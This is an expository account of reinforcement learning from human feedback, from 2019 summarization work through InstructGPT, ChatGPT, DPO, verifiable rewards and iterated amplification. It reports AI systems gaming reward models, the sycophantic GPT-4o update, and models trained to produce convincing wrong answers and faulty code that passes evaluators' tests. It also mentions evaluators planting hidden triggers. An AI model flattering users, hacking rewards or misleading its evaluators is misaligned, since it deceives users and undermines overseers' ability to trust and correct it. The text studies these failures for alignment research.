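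Ziegler and colleagues noted that this cannot explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries by people. They suspected that some labelers mainly checked whether the text was copied, since this is a quick way to confirm accuracy. When two of the researchers judged the same sets of four answers, they agreed about 60% of the time, but researchers and labelers agreed less than half the time. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that it had matched the labelers' preferences, but that these did not always match its own. As with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, the reward model had accurately learned its evaluators' flawed judgments. A high score from the labelers who supplied the training data is therefore weak evidence of quality.

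One run went wrong because somebody reorganizing the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was trained toward the lowest possible score while still writing natural English. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting labelers halt a bad run, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

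The team also reconsidered when to collect feedback. For summaries, they had collected labels on the current policy's output throughout the run and retrained the reward model 19 times, much as in 2017. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries by roughly two to one over those produced when all the labels were collected at the start. But a bug in any part of the system broke the whole run, and by the time the quality checks caught a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting feedback in batches instead. Labelers would judge a large set of answers, the reward model would train on those judgments and stay fixed while the policy trained, and then the cycle would repeat with answers from the new policy.

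A fixed reward model had let the Atari agents exploit its errors without correction. When labels are collected in batches, a policy can exploit an error until the next round, so training has to rely more on the KL penalty to limit this.

### Better labels, better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues applied the lessons of 2019 by collecting comparisons in batches and working much more closely with the labelers. They gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly sent them feedback on their work. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because labelers now chose between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%, rather than among four options. But labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers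 agreed with each other, which had not been true before.

The team again summarized Reddit posts, this time using models in the style of GPT-3 with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The models first learned from the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and then from 64,832 human comparisons. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large, trained only on the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. The models also summarized news articles well, without having trained on any.

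About a third of the larger model's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries, which cover more of the post. After the researchers corrected for length, labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. The reward model was more biased toward length than people were. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76% of the time, and the reward model only 63%. The reward model was sensitive to meaning, however. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, for example, it scored the correct version higher 97% of the time.

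In one experiment, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with the users' summaries. The summaries improved at first. As the policies moved further from the starting model, the predicted reward kept rising, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. This was the same kind of reward hacking seen in the Atari experiments, and the reward model's output gave no sign of when it began.

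ROUGE, a standard automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, failed even sooner than the reward model. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from ordinarily fine-tuned models, but on only about 50% when the summaries came from models trained on feedback, which is no better than guessing. Optimizing ROUGE also produced worse summaries than optimizing the reward model. For laboratories choosing a measure in 2020, this matters more than the reward model's flaws, because the usual alternative was cruder and also flawed.

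Labelers spent thousands of hours on the work, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on one graphics chip. Because of this expense, the team could not test the obvious alternative of spending the same money on high-quality summaries written by people and training on those. The study therefore shows that training on comparisons worked better than imitating the summaries Reddit users happened to write, but leaves open how it would have fared against imitating better ones.

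### InstructGPT

Users of a commercial model ask for many things besides summaries. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, often handled their requests badly because it had learned to continue web pages. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gave the example of asking it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with something about explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though the request were one line in a list.

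In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied preference learning to this problem and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers who had tried out earlier versions. The training had three stages:

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had written themselves, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions.
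2. **Reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this gave far more comparisons than prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractor preferred.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first stage answered about 31,000 customer prompts, for which nobody had written or ranked any answers. PPO adjusted it to earn more reward from the reward model, minus a KL penalty with β = 0.02.

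The second and third stages can be repeated with answers from the improved policy, but most of the comparisons in this project used answers from models that had gone through only the first stage. The table compares the recipe with the method that Christiano and colleagues used on Atari games and simulated robots.

| | 2017 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random behavior | A pretrained model that has learned from demonstrations |
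| What people compare | Two clips of one to two seconds | Four to nine whole answers |
| What the reward model scores | Each step | The whole answer |
| When people give feedback | Throughout training | In batches |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting policy | None | KL penalty |
| Human data | Up to 5,500 comparisons per task | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000 |

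Contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had much the same preferences. In tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

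The demonstrations accounted for some of the improvement. A model that had gone through only the first stage already did better than GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and reinforcement learning improved on it further. All of this took little computation compared with pretraining, and the final training of the largest model used less than 2% of what had gone into GPT-3.

Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid any method with a high one. Raising β did not solve the problem, but continuing to train the policy to predict some of the original pretraining text during reinforcement learning removed most of the decline. The model still trailed GPT-3 in translation and two of the reading tests.

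InstructGPT made simple mistakes too. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors may have favored hedged answers, and the reward model then learned to score hedging higher in general.

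More seriously, the models usually did what users asked even when this could cause harm. During training, contractors had put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's when both were told to write respectfully, but much more toxic when both were told to write toxic text. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

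Ouyang and colleagues specified whose preferences the models had learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor because of cost. The judgments also depended on the instructions the researchers wrote and on what OpenAI's customers chose to ask. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their work on current models did not address problems that would arise only with superhuman ones.

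### From the API to ChatGPT

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model in its API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. The API models used a "slightly different" training method from the one in the InstructGPT paper, according to a footnote.

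The difference was larger than the footnote suggested. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned these models to imitate human demonstrations and model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, without reinforcement learning against a reward model. Many outside researchers had spent months attributing the models' quirks to RLHF. OpenAI switched to PPO with a reward model for a later model, davinci-003, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explained. OpenAI used human judgment to select the training data in both cases, so the early commercial success of InstructGPT is evidence for human feedback in general, but not for the full 2017 method.

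ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. The main change was in how it collected data. For the first stage, trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. For the second stage, trainers chatted with the model, and OpenAI picked some of its messages at random, generated alternatives and had the trainers rank them. OpenAI then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

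At launch, ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases. OpenAI attributed this partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough, and partly to over-optimization of the reward model, an effect that Stiennon and colleagues had measured two years earlier.

ChatGPT also wrote plausible answers that were wrong. OpenAI considered this hard to fix, because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to draw on, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. More demonstrations could make the problem worse, because trainers write them from their own knowledge, while the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. If a trainer states a fact the model never learned, the model is trained to assert things it has no basis for.

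## RLHF in commercial models since ChatGPT

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, commercial laboratories still train models on human preferences, but these are now one of several sources of reward. They publish much less about their training than OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so most of the evidence comes from short passages in system cards, the reports released with new models. Companies that let anyone download their models, such as Meta and DeepSeek, tend to describe their methods more fully.

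### What laboratories still use human preferences for

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training, the stages after pretraining, in unusual detail. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model. InstructGPT used a single score, learned from contractors' rankings, for all of these qualities.

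In February 2026, Anthropic still listed RLHF in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, along with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, among the techniques for making the model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It also hired crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Later that year, in the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote only that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. It used nearly the same words for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic still mentions preference selection in both later cards, so people are probably still comparing answers, although some of their choices may be used to test models instead of training them.

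OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning" but gives no details. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a European Union template, lists conversations with users, text generated by other models, and examples of office work that experienced professionals helped create. It has no entry for preference comparisons, but the template covers the sources of data, not their uses, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped collecting such comparisons. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was also the first OpenAI model whose training other models significantly helped to supervise.

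Standard practice in 2026 therefore seems to be to use programs to check answers where possible and preferences to judge qualities such as tone and helpfulness. Some of these preferences come from people and others from models, but no leading laboratory publishes the proportions.

### Direct preference optimization

Standard RLHF is cumbersome because PPO usually requires a developer to run four networks at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a network that estimates future reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed how to train on the same preference comparisons with only the policy and the frozen copy.

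They began with the ideal policy under the KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

As before, π is the policy, ρ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The equation means that every policy is the ideal policy for some reward, which can be calculated from how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

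Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. If a person preferred answer y₊ to answer y₋, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\rho(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\rho(y_- \mid x)}$$

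At the start of training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so Δ is 0 and the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. With β = 0.1, Δ is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the prediction rises only to 0.53. For the prediction to reach 0.73, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's has to grow about 22,000-fold. A 10% change in the probability of each token compounds to that factor in a little over 100 tokens.

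Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimization (DPO) on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. DPO's larger attraction was convenience, since it is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of examples.

The fixed set of comparisons is also a weakness, because in basic DPO the policy never generates an answer during training, so nobody judges the new behavior it picks up. Basic DPO also cannot use prompts without comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's reward model could score answers to those too. Meta reduced the first problem for Llama 3 (2024) by repeating the process six times, with people comparing answers from the latest models in each round. It also kept a reward model to choose good answers for ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama 4 in 2025, Meta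 used reinforcement learning first, then a light round of DPO to correct remaining problems with response quality.

Developers use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the same behaviors they trained with the reward model it replaces, including conversation, style, helpfulness and when to refuse. The comparisons of responses that DPO trains on can come from people or from a model, and many developers now have a model make them.

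### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, called training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3* (2024). They applied it after fine-tuning the model on demonstrations and then training it with DPO. The model earned reward for reaching the known answer to a mathematics problem, or for obeying an instruction that a program can test, such as a word limit.

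The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed how far this could go in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without any human demonstrations or preferences. For each problem, the model wrote a group of 16 attempts. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code on test cases, and rewarded correct results. A second reward, for using the right format, had the same weight. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

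$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the group provides no signal, so the problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard. R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

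DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for these problems because it expected the policy to exploit them in long training runs. It still needed them for the finished R1 model, which also had to chat and write. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. A language model supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

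Verifiable rewards now cover mathematics, programming and other work with a testable result, including many tasks for agents that use software. They don't cover the quality of an essay or the tact of a reply. Checks can also be incomplete. A policy trained on only two simple tests isn't penalized for writing a program that passes both but would fail a third.

### Limits of the data and limits of the evaluator

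*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) is the largest survey of what goes wrong with RLHF. It classifies a problem as tractable if developers could address it with a better version of RLHF, and as fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, though it acknowledges that the boundary is soft. The tractable problems include careless mistakes by tired evaluators, unrepresentative evaluators, and malicious evaluators, who might plant a hidden trigger in the model by rewarding bad behavior whenever a certain phrase appears.

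RLHF has several kinds of fundamental problems, and helping evaluators judge better would solve only some of them. For example, people with different values disagree about which answer is better, and fitting a single reward function treats their disagreement as noise, so the majority wins. Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is. Suppose evaluators always see that behavior A is worth 1, but recognize that behavior B is worth 10 only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worthless. A then wins most comparisons, although evaluators value B four times as highly on average.

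Two of the fundamental problems are that people cannot evaluate hard tasks well and that models can mislead them. Casper and colleagues cited a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. More labels from the same people would repeat the same mistakes. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling were all attempts to address these problems.

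But evaluators sometimes lack information that would be easy to give them. Casper and colleagues classed the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object as a tractable case for this reason. Evidence that RLHF produces misleading models therefore has to show that nobody could have given the evaluators the information they lacked.

### How optimization wears out a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues had seen summaries get worse while their predicted reward kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for hundreds of policies would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparison labels and optimized policies against those smaller models. They could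 then use the gold model to score any policy at any point in training.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. In the simplest form of optimization, best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gold score then followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The score rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty gave no measurable benefit over stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend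 on their settings.

In this experiment the evaluator was right by definition, so all of the damage came from differences between the reward model and the evaluator. More data reduced these differences, which makes overoptimization largely a data problem. But more data never eliminated them, which is why Casper and colleagues classed reward hacking as a fundamental problem.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported that models trained with DPO and similar methods also got worse after a point, often before they had seen the whole dataset once. These methods have no separate reward model, but the policy still contains an implied reward with errors of its own. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models had learned some of the same errors from the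 same data. Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early and collecting fresh comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues did in Atari games, if people notice what has gone wrong.

### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. In 2023, Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how much of this behavior was caused by RLHF, since models that had only been pretrained were sycophantic too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for a cause in the preference data. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

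The best-documented case of sycophancy in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

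OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of each change.

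Both the training and the tests failed. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial had the same flaw as the new reward, because both measured whether users were pleased.

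Collecting more thumbs-up ratings would have made the model worse. But other people could tell that something was wrong, so the problem could be fixed. OpenAI had chosen the wrong evaluators and given their approval too much weight. It restored the old model, added tests for sycophancy and decided that concerns about behavior could block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

Sycophancy is harder to train out of a model when the people rating it benefit from the sycophancy in the short run. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were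 more willing to use it again. A company that trained on these users' ratings would therefore reward the answers that cause this harm.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether RLHF teaches models to fool their evaluators, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge the output for each question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

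After RLHF, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right. The reading task appears twice because the team tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a public website that compares chatbots.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
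|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they did not miss the faults through lack of effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

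Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found a serious problem in the reading task. The reward models never received the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded convincing. The policy received only the opening, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

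They then reran the version of the task with the general reward model. This time they used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but may not fully explain why it got worse. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

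In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Wen's team replied that many companies cut off long texts during training, and that withholding the story imitated evaluators who have no time to check a long source. The second point reasonably describes some real evaluators, but the original paper had presented its setup as standard RLHF and mentioned neither choice. The reading results show what a model learns when neither it nor its reward model can find the right answer, but they reveal little about how often this happens in commercial training.

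The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short, and that a length limit may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun the experiment, but they would have been somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The reward came from an automatic check of whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Wen's team chose this check because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests, and because it predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator did. The model learned to write programs that passed this weak check, and evaluators who relied on similar tests approved them.

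Developers could fix the problem in both tasks within ordinary RLHF, by showing the reward model the story or running more tests. Wen's team could count the errors only because the datasets came with correct answers and, for programming, an average of 34 tests per problem. A developer who trains a model to propose an economic policy has no correct answers to check it against. If the proposal contains a flaw that no available expert can find, a better reward model will learn the experts' mistaken approval more accurately.

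## Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is meant to give a model a teacher more capable than any one person. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, which copies of the model answer. The model then trains on the person's final answers until it can give them directly. Copies of the improved model can help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues published experiments with this scheme in October 2018.

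The researchers' example of a hard question was which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. Nobody can reliably label thousands of such comparisons, and it takes about ten years to see how a finished system turns out. But a person could ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and a model could estimate construction costs by looking for comparable projects. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how much risk to accept. The researchers hoped the model would learn those judgments while learning to analyze transit systems.

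### The training loop

The paper calls the person H and the model X, and writes Amplify^H(X) for the system made up of H and several copies of X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sample questions with X's help. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these H gives a final answer. The software records every step.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the records to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers.
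3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to predict the final answers from process 3 when it sees only the question.

H′ reduces the amount of human labor needed. H′ has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole problem. But X's answers change during training, so H has to keep supplying new examples of how to combine them.

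X begins by answering at random, so it can't help H at first. H can still answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X to answer, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, X eventually approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of H. If each copy asked three subquestions and the tree of questions went ten levels down, the bottom level alone would have 59,049 copies. Nobody has to assemble this team, because each round splits a question only once and relies on what X learned in earlier rounds.

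H doesn't have to read everything a question is about, either. For a question about a hundred-page document, H could ask about smaller and smaller parts until each subquestion concerns a single fact. The finished model may instead learn a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole, which the researchers considered an advantage because solving the parts separately can be very inefficient.

The scheme resembles AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network suggests moves, a search uses the network to look ahead and find better ones, and the network is trained to suggest those. In amplification, H working with copies of X takes the place of the search. But amplification has no outside check on its answers, as Go has in the rules that determine who has won. A good answer is defined as whatever H's way of splitting questions and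 combining answers produces, so X will learn H's mistakes as well.

Iterated amplification depends on H and several copies of X doing better together than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues argued that this is a modest requirement. Even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another when a task does not divide into parallel parts. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which the copies don't have.

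### A worked example

One of the tasks in the experiments was to follow a chain of numbers. Suppose 1 leads to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 back to 1. Where does someone who starts at 1 end up after 64 steps? Mathematicians call such an arrangement a permutation, σ, and write the answer as σ⁶⁴(1). H splits the question with the rule

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big)$$

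H asks X which number 32 steps from 1 lead to, then which number another 32 steps lead to. X can answer if it has already learned to follow chains of 32 steps. It learned those from chains of 16, and so on down to single steps, which H can look up.

| Steps from 1 | First half | Second half | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 step from 1 leads to 3 | 1 step from 3 leads to 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 steps from 1 lead to 6 | 2 steps from 6 lead to 7 | 7 |
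| 8 | 4 steps from 1 lead to 7 | 4 steps from 7 lead to 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 steps from 1 lead to 3 | 8 steps from 3 lead to 6 | 6 |
| 32 | 16 steps from 1 lead to 6 | 16 steps from 6 lead to 7 | 7 |
| 64 | 32 steps from 1 lead to 7 | 32 steps from 7 lead to 3 | 3 |

The answer is right because this chain returns to 1 every seven steps, and 63 is a multiple of seven. In the experiments, the chains had up to 64 numbers and the questions covered up to 63 steps. For an odd number of steps, H takes one extra step at the end.

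Training saves work here because X learns to answer questions of each length directly, and H never needs more than two of X's answers. Without training, someone who followed the splitting rule all the way down would still have to look up 64 single steps.

### Five toy tasks

The other four tasks were similar puzzles about numbers and networks. The last column of the table shows how many times the researchers had to consult H during training.

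| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a chain lead after many steps? | Follow two chains of half the length | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Find the values of the other two | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
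| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a point? | Find a point nearer to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

Some splits did not make the question smaller. To find the first step of a shortest path, H asked X that same question, compared X's answer with another suggestion (sometimes a random neighboring point), and kept the better one. X could learn from this because the result only had to be slightly better than its own answer.

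X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, although it used about twice as much computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, far too many to get from an expert, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more decompositions.

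The training was stable, but errors grew with depth. X was always slightly less accurate than the combined system it imitated. The combined system was slightly less accurate on questions that needed one more level of splitting, because it relied on several of X's answers being right. When those answers contradicted each other, H returned a question mark instead of a guess.

In these experiments, a hand-written program played H instead of a person, and it always split the question correctly. The results showed that the training loop works when somebody already knows how to split the problem, but the researchers acknowledged that they "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

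### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a research nonprofit whose board has included Christiano, tried to find out whether people can split problems in this way. Ought (2018) called the project "factored cognition", which meant solving hard problems by giving small pieces to people who do not know the big picture. Ought used people throughout because language models could not yet play the part of X.

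In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations met online for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each participant saw one small piece of the problem, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, so the groups finished only a few. Ought (2018) thought the groups could solve most of the questions with more time and practice. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

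Ought also had people work on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes and left notes for the next. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. Some participants could not have solved these puzzles alone, so splitting the work may have had little to do with the low number solved.

In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting the task to splitting the evaluation of answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that any interesting task produced a huge tree of subquestions. Another reason, which concerns amplification directly, is that if a model cannot copy a demonstration exactly, the demonstration alone does not determine which inexact copy is better. An evaluation can determine this, so it can serve as a reward.

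In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was honest about the contents of a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions, and another judge assessed the experts' answers to each question in the same way. The resulting trees of questions were still huge. In one case, 22 people worked for more than two months on a tree that grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and they never reached an answer. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full time.

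The last experiment in the series was smaller and easier to interpret. Ought (2020) had experts write claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews, each either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert who wrote a claim supported it with quotations, or with subclaims that had their own quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. If the judges together found any step unlikely to be valid, Ought counted the whole claim as false.

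The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. When judges saw only the claim, the procedure classified 55% correctly. Accuracy rose to 65% when quotations were added, and to 69% when subclaims were added too. The researchers had chosen the cutoffs for each version after seeing the data, and other cutoffs could lower the full method's accuracy to 55%. With the best cutoffs, the full method accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Judges disagreed widely when evaluating the same step, and Ought called the method "brittle".

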